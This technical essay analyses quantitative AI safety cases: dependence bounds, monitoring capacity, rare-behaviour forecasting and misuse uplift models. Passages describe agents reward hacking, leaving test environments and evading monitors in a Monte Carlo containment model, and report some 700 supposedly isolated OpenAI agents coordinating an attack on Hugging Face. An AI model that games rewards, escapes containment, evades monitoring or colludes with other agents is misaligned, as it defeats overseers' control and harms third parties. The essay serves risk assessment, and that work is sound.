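In the worked model, the bounds on the mean of $R$ depend on how much the analyst assumes about the dependence between variables. If $n$ and $a$ are independent of everything else, and only the dependence between $s$ and $u$ is unknown, the mean lies between 0.026 and 0.17. This range includes the threshold of 0.1, so the analyst needs evidence about how $s$ and $u$ are related to determine whether the mean is acceptable.

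If the dependence among all four parameters is unknown, the exceedance probability could be anything from zero to about 64%. It would be zero if every pair of logarithms had a correlation of −1/3, because the four uncertainties would then cancel and $R$ would always be 0.01. To find the upper limit, suppose $R$ exceeds 0.1 with probability $p$. The average of $\ln R$ in those cases must then be above $\ln 0.1$. Each parameter can contribute at most the average of its logarithm over the top fraction $p$ of its distribution. For the four lognormal parameters, the sum of these maximum contributions is too small once $p$ exceeds 64%.

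A range of 0–64% is too wide to support a decision. Bounds are most useful when even the worst one is acceptable, or when the analyst can rule out part of the range, for instance because she is sure that higher capability does not make monitoring easier.

### Confidence in a chain of claims

The same question arises when a safety case contains no risk model at all. Suppose its conclusion requires ten claims to be true, and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, her confidence that all ten are true should be $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. Without that assumption, the elementary bounds for claims $C_1$ to $C_m$ are

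$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1 - P(C_i)\right) \;\le\; P(\text{all are true}) \;\le\; \min_i P(C_i)$$

as long as the left-hand side is not negative. For the ten claims, this gives a range of 50–95%. The confidence is 50% if at most one claim can be false at a time, so that the ten doubts of 5% add up. It is 95% if all ten claims stand or fall together.

An argument that needs every claim to be true is stronger if the claims tend to be true or false together. A system of monitors is weaker if the monitors tend to fail together, because only one of them has to work. Shared weaknesses also hurt an argument when either of two lines of reasoning would be enough to establish the conclusion. When the developer is 90% confident in each line, she can be 99% confident in the conclusion if they are independent, but only 90% confident if the same mistake would undermine both.

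Barrett and colleagues applied such calculations to part of a published safety case template. The template argues that an AI system cannot help people carry out cyber attacks that would otherwise be beyond them. The part they chose covers entirely new forms of attack, which developers cannot test for in advance. It claims that the developer would detect such an attack and take the system offline within seven days. This requires the developer to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more, and shut the system down within one day after that.

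For the sake of illustration, they assigned these three claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, given the evidence. They also assigned probabilities to four side-claims, which state why the evidence or the reasoning is relevant. They combined the seven numbers in two ways:

- The product method multiplies them and gave a confidence of 0.2.
- The sum-of-doubts method subtracts every doubt from 1. The result was negative, so they rounded it up to zero.

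The sum of doubts is exact when no two doubts can be justified at once, not when the doubts are independent, as Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say. It gives a valid lower bound on confidence under any dependence. With these inputs, the true confidence could be anywhere from zero to 0.6, the probability of the weakest claim.

Barrett and colleagues also worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in this part of the case. To reach it, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components. The product method, which assumes independence, gives 99.27%, and the sum of doubts gives 99.29%. So when every doubt is small, dropping the assumption of independence barely raises the confidence required. They expect 99.3% to be extremely difficult to reach for claims about future events, and the seven components are only a small part of a full safety case.

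Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their claims are probably dependent. The same budget, people and research may support detection, revision and shutdown, and a shutdown decision relies on information from the monitoring. If a good team makes all three claims more likely, multiplying their probabilities understates the joint confidence. They also point out that both methods penalise thoroughness, because stating an extra necessary claim lowers the result even when the argument already assumed it. They use Assurance 2.0, which lets analysts compensate by adjusting the numbers by hand, but they note that such adjustments are subjective and hard to reproduce.

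### One reviewer behind many pieces of evidence

Safety engineers usually draw an argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. A tree cannot show that two distant pieces of evidence rely on the same person or equipment. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, became interested in this problem after engineers discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. The safety case had already been issued, and the discovery cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment.

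They calculate confidence with formulas from Bayesian networks. When several pieces of evidence each support a claim by themselves, they use a "noisy-OR":

$$P(\text{claim}) = 1 - (1 - k)\prod_i (1 - x_i v_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the confidence in a piece of evidence, $v_i$ is how strongly it would support the claim if it were sound, and $k$ is the confidence in the claim without any of the evidence. In the paper's example, the evidence that an algorithm is correct consists of test results ($x = 0.9$, $v = 0.17$) and a formal proof that nobody has fully checked ($x = 0.5$, $v = 1$). With $k$ at zero, confidence in the claim is 58%. It would rise only to 59% if the test results were completely trustworthy, but to 92% if confidence in the proof rose to 90%. This one-at-a-time analysis correctly directs effort to the proof. But the formula multiplies the doubts, so it assumes that the tests and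 the proof do not share a weakness.

Hobbs and colleagues looked for shared weaknesses by labelling each piece of evidence with details such as its author, its approver, the equipment used and the time of approval. They tried this on a safety case for a system that controls a train's power and brakes, with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. A program that searched for suspicious patterns flagged a 29-page verification report that a reviewer had approved less than three hours after receiving it. The program then found that she had approved almost all the verification reports. When it lowered confidence in all her approvals together, confidence in the main claim fell by 67.68%.

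The precise figure means little, because the safety case was an artificial example and Hobbs and colleagues do not report how far the program lowered confidence in each approval. A milder doubt would have produced a smaller drop. The more useful result is that doubting one person's approvals affected so much of the argument, which testing any single piece of evidence would not have revealed. The program still changed one thing at a time, but it changed a shared cause instead of a single node in the tree. An analyst can do the same with a risk model by varying the agent's capability and letting both $s$ and $u$ change with it.

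The approach finds only the dependencies that someone has recorded. Hobbs and colleagues found it tedious to enter the details by hand and suggest extracting them automatically from a company's document system. They also admit that a reviewer could defeat the check by waiting two days before approving a report she had not read.

### Whether the confidence figures mean anything

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016; journal version 2017) questions the whole practice. Graydon and Holloway examined a range of proposed techniques for NASA and found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results when working engineers used them. Proponents had rarely run controlled experiments or compared their calculations with historical cases, and usually presented one example in which the answer looked plausible.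 Graydon and Holloway showed that the techniques could also give implausible answers.

Hobbs and colleagues respond to complaints that experts cannot give accurate confidence levels and that software turns rough guesses into figures with many decimal places. They treat the levels as starting points to vary and look only at ratios, such as the proportional fall in confidence when a reviewer is doubted. These ratios are less sensitive to the starting numbers, but they still depend on the formula that combines those numbers, and they will be wrong if the formula wrongly treats two claims as independent.

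Barrett and colleagues concede that credible numbers are very hard to obtain, but argue that estimating them improves a safety case by exposing its weak points. They also favour checking that the reasoning is sound before attaching any probabilities, because a calculation cannot repair an argument whose conclusion does not follow. Another possible reply is to report only the bounds. These follow from the laws of probability, so they are correct if the inputs are right and the conclusion follows from the claims, but they may be too wide to use.

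None of these replies supplies the missing evidence, which would be a record of many safety cases in which claims held with 90% confidence turned out to be true about nine times in ten. The cyber fragment and the train controller are illustrative examples of the kind Graydon and Holloway criticised. They are good evidence that dependence can greatly change a calculated confidence, but they don't establish whether any of the calculated values is close to correct.

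## How capability, monitoring and deployment scale affect one another

In the worked model, capability, monitoring and scale have separate parameters, so an analyst can change one and hold the others fixed, but a developer often can't do this with a real system. If she releases a more capable agent, the monitor may miss more of what it does, and if twice as many people use the agent, the same reviewers have twice as many alerts to check. These are changes in the system, whereas the correlation between $s$ and $u$ described her uncertainty about a fixed system.

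### Capability and monitoring

If a new version of the agent doubles both the chance that an unstopped attempt succeeds and the monitor's miss rate, $R$ rises fourfold, to 0.04. More generally, an upgrade that multiplies $s$ by $g$ and $u$ by $g^b$ multiplies the risk by $g^{1+b}$. The exponent $b$ describes how monitoring responds to capability. For an upgrade with $g = 3$, $R$ is 0.03 if monitoring is unaffected ($b = 0$), 0.09 if $u$ rises by the same factor as $s$ ($b = 1$) and 0.27 if $u$ rises by the square of that factor ($b = 2$). If the developer uses the better model to build a monitor that divides $u$ by $g$ ($b = -1$), the risk does not change.

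Even the sign of $b$ is uncertain. The research group EleutherAI expects more capable AI to be better both at evading monitors and at building them, but says that whether it will actually help to build them is a complex and path-dependent question. The group simulated a contest between cooperative and uncooperative AI work, drawing the uncertain rates at random. With its central estimates, uncooperative work settles at about 25% of the total, well above the 10% that the group treats as high risk. Making detection and repair three to six times more effective would bring that share just under 10%. EleutherAI warns against treating the result as a forecast, partly because the calibration assumes that all misbehaviour is self-propagating, which is not true today.

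In the simulation, uncooperative AI also undermines supervision, so observed misbehaviour rises less than actual misbehaviour, and every good path has a bad one that looks almost the same. This still matters for a safety case, because a developer who has guessed $b$ wrongly might not find out from her incident log.

She can measure it instead, by running the same monitor on staged attempts by the old agent and the new one. She needs about 1,100 attempts from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level.

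### More alerts than reviewers can check

The simplest way to scale up a test result is to multiply the failure rate by the expected number of queries, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does. This works if the rate stays the same as volume grows, but the rate changes when monitoring depends on a fixed number of human reviewers.

Suppose every dangerous attempt in the worked model raises an alert, and only a human reviewer can stop it. Nearly all alerts are false alarms, so their number grows with the number of tasks. Reviewers can check every alert today, and they fail to stop 2% of the dangerous attempts. If volume doubles and they check alerts at random, half go unchecked. The miss rate becomes

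$$0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.51$$

The number of attempts also doubles, so the risk rises by a factor of $2 \times 0.51 / 0.02 = 51$, from 0.01 to 0.51 incidents a year. Doubling $n$ alone would raise it only to 0.02.

The risk increases many times over well before deployment volume doubles. Without any monitoring, the agent would cause 0.5 incidents a year at today's volume. Reviewers prevent 0.49 of these and have no time to prevent more, so if volume is $v$ times today's, with $v$ at least 1, the risk is $R = 0.5v - 0.49$ incidents a year.

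| Volume relative to today | Miss rate | $R$ with fixed review capacity | $R$ if only $n$ changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.011 |
| 1.18 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.01 | 0.05 |

Growth of 18% is enough to break the safety claim, whereas the earlier one-at-a-time analysis put the break-even point at ten times today's volume. Adding the capacity limit to the joint simulation, with capacity equal to the median volume, raises the exceedance probability from 12% to about 41%. One-at-a-time analysis would also catch the problem if the formula included the limit, since raising $n$ to its high value would then give $R = 2.01$. It misses the problem because the miss rate in the original formula does not depend on volume.

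These calculations do not describe a real review team, so their assumptions matter. Spare capacity delays the failure but does little to reduce its severity. If reviewers could handle 2.5 times today's alerts, the claim would hold until volume reached 2.65 times today's. Ranking alerts by suspicion helps more. If volume doubles and reviewers check the top half of the ranking, the claim holds as long as that half contains at least 92% of the dangerous attempts.

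Automatic blocking helps too. Suppose software stops 90% of attempts and reviewers stop 80% of the rest, which again gives a miss rate of 2%. Doubling the volume then raises the miss rate only to 6%, and $R$ to 0.06. The developer could also help reviewers keep up by raising the score at which the monitor sends an alert, but some dangerous attempts would then no longer trigger an alert.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in testing

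A test can also be too small to show dangerous attempts that would occur in a large deployment. If they occur in one task in ten million, the base value of $a$, a test of a million tasks has only about a 10% chance of containing one, while the deployment would contain about ten a year. If the test contains none, it rules out, at 95% confidence, only values of $a$ above $3 \times 10^{-6}$, which is thirty times the base value and would make $R$ 0.3. Lowering this limit to the break-even value of $10^{-6}$ would take three million tasks without a dangerous attempt.

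Scale changes how much the developer relies on tasks that her test probably left out, but it does not change $a$ here, because $a$ is an average over all tasks, including the strangest ones.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) shows how misleading a small test can be. Five openly available models were given 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when it gave its most predictable answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% on the first test but reached only 64% on the second, so the small test did not reveal the difference between the two models. An automated judge marked the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even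 if every answer were harmless. The judge is probably more accurate than that, since another model, Olmo-3-7B, reached only 18%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast what will happen at volumes larger than the test. For each test query they measure an elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. It is often tiny but not zero, so it carries information even when no test response was bad. They convert it to a score $\psi$ and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores:

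$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p) \qquad \ln S(\psi) \approx A\psi + B$$

$S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$. One query in $N$ scores above the $\psi$ at which $S(\psi) = 1/N$, so the forecast score for the worst of $N$ queries is $-(\ln N + B)/A$.

In effect, $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, so $-\ln p$ has shrunk by a third. The forecast for the worst query in 10,000 is then $10^{-2.67}$, or about 1 in 460, and for the worst in 100,000 it is $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1 in 60.

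The main experiments used Claude models and machine-written queries about 19 hazardous substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a lognormal distribution to $-\ln p$.

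Although 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In most of these misses, the forecast and the value it was compared with must both have been very small, because the average absolute error was below 0.02.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Real users may behave differently, and attackers adapt.

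A later test was less favourable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The paper's theory gives one way this can happen. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 belongs to an especially risky kind. A test of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none, while a deployment of a million would contain about ten. If the test includes none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and a better way of drawing it would not correct the forecast.

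Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast can also be too high, in their case for an automated toxicity score with a natural ceiling. Because the forecast can err in either direction, a developer cannot correct it with a fixed margin. They propose fine-tuning the model until the forecast is accurate. On toxic prompts, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model. But they warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk.

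Few forecasts of this kind have been checked against a real deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report such a check at OpenAI, using a different forecasting method. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and counted how often it misbehaved. In 13 cases where the real rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times, compared with 7 times for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions of the rates themselves were no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model.

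The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, when the actual rate was 35.2. An error that large in $a$ would raise the worked model's result from 0.01 to 0.21. OpenAI reports that 95% of predictions made from public chat data instead of private logs were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. These figures concern fairly common misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

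### A thousand copies of one model

Jones and colleagues also calculate the chance of at least one bad response across a whole deployment. They multiply the chances that each response is harmless, which is correct if responses to different queries are independent. Responses from copies of one agent may not be independent, because the copies have the same flaws, often run on the same infrastructure, and may be able to influence one another.

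Suppose a developer runs a thousand copies, and each has a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day:

| | Copies fail independently | Copies all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | about 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |

If a single failure would be a catastrophe, independent copies are far more dangerous than copies that fail together. Copies that fail together are the greater concern if the developer can cope with a few failures but not with hundreds. The worked model gives the same $R$ for both kinds of copies, because $R$ is an expected number and doesn't depend on whether the copies fail together.

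Joint failure also makes limited human review less effective. Suppose the reviewers can deal with ten failing agents a day. If the copies fail independently, the expected number of failures left over is practically zero. If they all fail together, it is $0.001 \times 990 = 0.99$ a day, so the reviewers prevent almost none of the expected failures.

Tests can easily miss this. If a thousand copies share every flaw, testing them all for a day amounts to one trial, which would find no failure 99.9% of the time. Testing the copies separately on different days would eventually establish the 0.001 probability but would not show whether they fail together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports a joint failure in July 2026, when roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated communicated with one another and about 700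 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### A simulation with capability and monitoring in one model

Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, built a Monte Carlo model of such incidents. It has five stages: the agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, leaves its test environment, obtains usable access, keeps that access, and goes undetected. An incident requires all five. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 for the agent's capability, the pressure to score well, the difficulty of the task and the weakness of four controls. Each stage has its own formula. For example, the probability that the agent goes undetected is

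$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-1.4 \,+\, 2.3m \,+\, 1.2w)}}$$

where $m$ is the weakness of monitoring and $w$ the weakness of authorisation. Ozer and colleagues ran the model 100,000 times for each of four configurations:

| Configuration | Runs that ended in an incident |
|---|---|
| All four controls weak | 2.50% |
| Only network isolation strong | 1.87% |
| Only monitoring strong | 1.09% |
| All four controls strong | 0.30% |

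Every distribution and coefficient is an assumption, as Ozer and colleagues say, so the percentages are not estimates of how often real agents escape. The comparisons between configurations are more useful, but they also follow from the assumptions.

Capability affects four of the five stages, so its combined effect is large. With the other inputs at their averages for weak controls, raising capability from 0.4 to 0.8 increases each of the four probabilities by 45% to 56% and makes an incident about five times as likely. But the formula for going undetected doesn't include capability, so a more capable agent in the model is no better at avoiding detection. This leaves out much of the link between capability and monitoring that $b$ describes.

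Ozer and colleagues present a grid of capability against monitoring weakness as evidence that the two interact. These are nine of its 25 cells, with group 5 the most capable agents or the weakest monitoring:

| Monitoring weakness | Capability group 3 | Capability group 4 | Capability group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 5 | 1.62% | 3.71% | 6.20% |
| Group 3 | 0.97% | 2.29% | 4.21% |
| Group 1 | 1.92% | 3.39% | 0.00% |

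The note under the grid gives group 5 as the strongest monitoring, but the row labels and the rates suggest the reverse. The groups look like equal slices of the range from 0 to 1, although the paper calls them quintiles, which would put about 4,000 runs in each cell. The bottom row is mostly noise because, with equal slices, the distribution for weak controls would put only about 160 of the 100,000 runs there. The row's two non-zero rates match one incident in 52 runs and two in 59.

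The top two rows are more reliable. Moving from capability group 3 to group 5 adds 4.6 percentage points when monitoring is weakest and 3.2 points in the middle row. Both are roughly fourfold increases. The parameters therefore interact when effects are measured in percentage points, as in any model that multiplies probabilities, but show little sign of interaction on a logarithmic scale. Ozer and colleagues conclude that monitoring requirements should rise with capability. That is sensible advice, but the grid adds little support for it beyond what follows from choosing to multiply probabilities.

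The paper's ranking of the inputs cannot show interactions, because it correlates each input separately with whether an incident occurred. Capability ranks first, with a correlation of 0.088, followed by monitoring weakness at 0.034. Authorisation weakness ranks last at 0.005, although the abstract lists it among the greatest influences. Together, the seven correlations account for only about 1% of the variance in outcomes. Much of the rest is due to chance, because each run ends with random draws for the five stages. Recording each run's probability of an incident, rather than whether one occurred, would remove this randomness and let an analyst calculate Sobol indices.

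The four configurations do not show how isolation and monitoring work together either, because none of them makes only those two controls strong. Judging from the formulas, their effects should roughly multiply, because isolation affects only the second stage and monitoring only the last two. Strong isolation alone leaves 75% of the incidents and strong monitoring alone leaves 44%, so together they should leave about a third, with incidents in about 0.8% of runs. The configuration with every control strong reduces this to 0.30%, but it also strengthens credentials and authorisation, and it draws isolation and monitoring from a slightly stronger distribution than the single-control configurations do. Testing every combination of the four controls would take 16 configurations.

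Ozer and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on their coefficients. They multiplied each coefficient by a random factor between 0.75 and 1.25, reran all four configurations, and repeated this 300 times. Strong controls gave the lowest incident rate every time and weak controls the highest. But factors in that range can't change a coefficient's sign, so weaker controls always raise the risk, and only sampling noise could have changed which configurations came first and last. The size of the benefit is more informative than the ranking. Making all four controls strong reduced incidents by 81–93% in the middle 90% of repetitions.

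The controls were also independent in all 300 repetitions. Ozer and colleagues accept that a single misconfiguration could weaken isolation, credentials and monitoring at once, which would make layered controls less effective than in the simulation. Each run contains one agent, so the results do not cover deployment scale or agents that fail together.

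## Simulated estimates of harm from AI misuse

Two models published in 2025 estimate the harm from people who deliberately misuse AI, whereas the agents in the simulation by Ozer and colleagues misbehave without being asked to. Both models use Monte Carlo simulation, but one samples the timing of the misuse and holds every parameter fixed, while the other samples the parameters and averages over random outcomes.

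### How much time safeguards cost a novice

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that an AI assistant adds little to the risk of large-scale harm by novices. In the paper, a novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt means more than two weeks of trying. The assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, so the argument depends on how much the safeguards slow a novice down.

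The developer measures this with a red team, people she pays to get around the safeguards. Each member works through a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many the assistant has fulfilled after a given time. A separate team estimates how much time a user would lose if their account were banned, and the developer adds that time to the red team's results.

An "uplift model" then converts the time into risk. Threat experts estimate the expected number of attempts a year, $a$, and the expected damage per successful attempt, $D$. They also estimate how long novices are willing to keep trying, which varies from person to person and has the density $f_T(t)$. If $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$, the expected damage per year is

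$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

There are three versions of $p(t)$: $p_{\text{none}}$ without the assistant, $p_{\text{pre}}$ with an assistant that has no safeguards, and $p_{\text{post}}$ with the safeguarded one. The third comes from the second:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the number of requests a novice makes per day without safeguards, and $E(r)$ is the total time safeguards add to getting $r$ requests fulfilled. With $r$ requests fulfilled, he has made the same progress as he would without safeguards, but $E(r)$ later. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

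In an invented example, every novice gives up after exactly 100 days. His chance of success by then is 1% with no assistant and 10% with an unsafeguarded one, and with the unsafeguarded assistant it grows in proportion to time. Safeguards make him lose four days for every day of useful work, so in 100 days he gets only as far as he would in 20 with an unsafeguarded assistant, and his chance of success is 2%. With ten attempts a year and $50 million of damage per success, the risk is $5 million a year with no assistant, $50 million with the unsafeguarded one and $10 million with the safeguarded one. The uplift from the safeguarded assistant is therefore $5 million a year.

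The paper's formula for the risk with no assistant contains $p_{\text{pre}}$ where it should have $p_{\text{none}}$. This looks like a misprint, because Clymer and colleagues define $p_{\text{none}}$ for this purpose but never use it in their equations. Code that copied the formula would subtract the risk of the unsafeguarded assistant. Safeguards can only slow a novice down, so the calculated uplift would never be positive and every assistant would pass. In the example, the uplift would be −$40 million.

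The corrected formula can still give a negative uplift if the safeguards are very strong. Suppose the novice loses 19 days to them for every useful day. He then gets through five days' worth of work in 100, and his chance of success is 0.5%, half of what it would be with no assistant. A real novice would stop using the assistant, but in the model he keeps making the same requests. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false and that all of them can be made conservative. A developer could make this assumption conservative by never letting $p_{\text{post}}$ fall below $p_{\text{none}}$.

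### Three months' warning

Safeguards can also fail after release, for instance if someone publishes a trick that defeats all of them. The hypothetical developer promises to fix the problem, or restrict access, within one month of seeing that risk is heading toward the threshold. Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to check whether one month is fast enough.

Each run draws a random start time for every attempt. On a chosen day the safeguards collapse, and novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the speed the assistant allows without safeguards. The simulation calculates the expected number of successes on each day. In the published example, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the collapse, so a response that takes one month is fast enough. The one-month figure is an arbitrary placeholder for the time a real developer would need to respond.

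The start times are the only thing that varies between runs. The number of attempts is fixed, and the program adds up probabilities of success instead of drawing successes at random. Averaging many runs therefore only smooths the curve, and an integral over the start times would produce the same curve with no random draws at all. The three months is a single best estimate, however many runs lie behind it. (The printed pseudo-code also appears to count progress made before the collapse twice. If the simulation did the same, the true delay would be longer than three months for the same parameters.)

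The same approach applied to the worked model would hold $R$ at 0.01 and simulate the dates of incidents. A million simulated years would contain about 10,000 incidents, but the results would not reflect the 12% chance that $R$ is above 0.1.

Uncertainty about the parameters can easily use up the margin. In the invented example, a novice who finishes $d$ days after the collapse has worked at full speed for $d$ days and at a fifth of that speed for the rest. The uplift on that day, in millions of dollars a year, is

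$$U(d) = 5 + 0.4\,d \qquad (0 \le d \le 100)$$

With a threshold of $25 million a year, the developer has 50 days. If there are 40% more attempts than she thought, or each success does 40% more damage, she has 32 days, and a one-month response is still just in time. If both are 40% higher, she has 19 days, and the claim fails.

Clymer and colleagues rely on conservative choices instead of a distribution. For example, the red team should be more skilled than the novices, and it may pick the easiest requests first. The safety case also includes the claim that experts have estimated the uplift model's parameters conservatively, with "expert assessment" as the evidence.

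The uplift is a difference between two risks, so it isn't always obvious which choice is conservative. In the example, raising a novice's chance of success with no assistant from 1% to 2% cuts the uplift from $5 million to zero, though it may look cautious because it assumes that novices are more dangerous. Cautious choices also compound, as they did in the Superfund assessments. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf".

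The paper describes its uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters and advises caution wherever a safety case is highly sensitive to the model's details. That is good advice, but the paper contains no sensitivity analysis, so readers cannot tell whether the three-month result is highly sensitive to those details.

### Nine models of cyber attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine models and samples their parameters. Most of the main contributors work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. Each model covers one kind of attacker and target, ranging from amateurs who defraud small firms to state agencies engaged in espionage. Like the general model described earlier, each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success to get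 the expected damage per year.

They first estimated each factor for a baseline world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, using crime statistics, case studies and reports from security firms. Much of this evidence is poor, because attackers publish little and victims often don't disclose attacks. One expert with relevant experience reviewed each baseline model.

In their separate paper on the method, Murray and colleagues describe a test of such a review. They replaced three of a model's twelve probabilities with false values, wrote plausible reasons for them and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. He objected to all three. They had raised one best guess from 50% to 85%, which he called "probably a little high", and he suggested 60%. His objections support the process, but 60% is still above the original 50%, so the false value may have raised his estimate. The test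 is also very limited evidence because it involved only one reviewer and three false values.

### Asking experts what a benchmark score implies

The next step was to estimate how each factor would change if attackers had AI of a given ability. Ability means performance on one of two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. Murray and colleagues ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and chose five. For each one, as in Murray's earlier study, they asked what the factor would be if that task were the hardest the AI could solve.

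They put these questions to people in a two-round Delphi study. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. Each expert first worked alone and gave four numbers for every estimate: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and individually gave a second, final set of estimates, which did not have to agree. One attack model has ten factors to estimate at five levels of ability, which makes 50 estimates, or 200 numbers, per expert in each round.

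That was too much work to repeat nine times, so the human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary security specialists and asking it to answer as each one. They used only one round of estimates because a second did not noticeably improve them. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

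### From answers to a distribution of damage

The computer fits a distribution to each answer. For probabilities it uses a beta distribution, which always lies between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it uses a PERT distribution, a version of the beta with adjustable limits. If the limits are $l$ and $h$ and the best guess is $m$, its mean is

$$\mu = \frac{l + 4m + h}{6}$$

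The best guess is the mode of the PERT distribution, its most likely value, so the mean can be much higher. With a best guess of 10 and limits of 1 and 100, the mean is 23.5. Unlike the lognormal distributions in the worked model, a PERT distribution has an upper limit that simulated values can never exceed.

An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds. The experts estimated each step's chance of success given that the previous step had succeeded, and the model multiplies these chances. This captures some of the dependence between steps, but how much depends on how an expert reads the question. Suppose half of all targets are weak, so that each step works 90% of the time, and the other half are strong, so that each step works 30% of the time. The chance of completing ten steps is then 17%. An expert who takes "the previous step succeeded" to mean that all earlier steps succeeded will reach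 this figure. An expert who considers only the previous step will reach 4.5%, because nine successes are much stronger evidence of a weak target than one is. Treating the steps as independent would give 0.6%.

Each run uses one randomly chosen expert's values for all the factors, to avoid the cancellation described earlier. Suppose one of two experts gives values three times as high as the other's for all four factors. The pessimist's total is then 81 times the optimist's. If the optimist's total is 1, using one expert per run gives 1 or 81 with equal probability, and a mean of 41. Choosing an expert separately for each factor would give a mean of 16, and a total of 81 in only one run out of 16 on average.

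The simulation omits other links between factors. For example, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that is more likely to succeed should attract more attackers, but the simulation does not account for how uncertainty in one of these factors affects the other.

The simulation also leaves out chance, so the spread of its results represents only epistemic uncertainty. The method paper mentions a two-level simulation as a possible extension but omits it for simplicity. Leaving out chance makes little difference for common frauds, where thousands of small losses add up to roughly the expected total. But rare attacks on large infrastructure might cause no damage in most years and enormous damage in one. For these attacks, a 10% chance that *expected* damage exceeds $1 billion is quite different from a 10% chance of losing more than $1 billion next year.

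### What the cyber models estimate

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first, which they call the state of the art, dates from October 2025. It corresponds to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of Cybench tasks, and to an OpenAI coding agent that solved 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. Scores were rising quickly, from only about 20% on Cybench for models from early 2025, so the label is not a reliable description of AI a year later. The second level is AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks. This is the highest setting, so the risk models treat AI that barely reaches it the same as AI that far exceeds it.

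With AI at the October 2025 level, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in amateur email fraud. The estimates were higher still with AI that solves both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues found no clear sign that AI helps unskilled and skilled attackers to different degrees.

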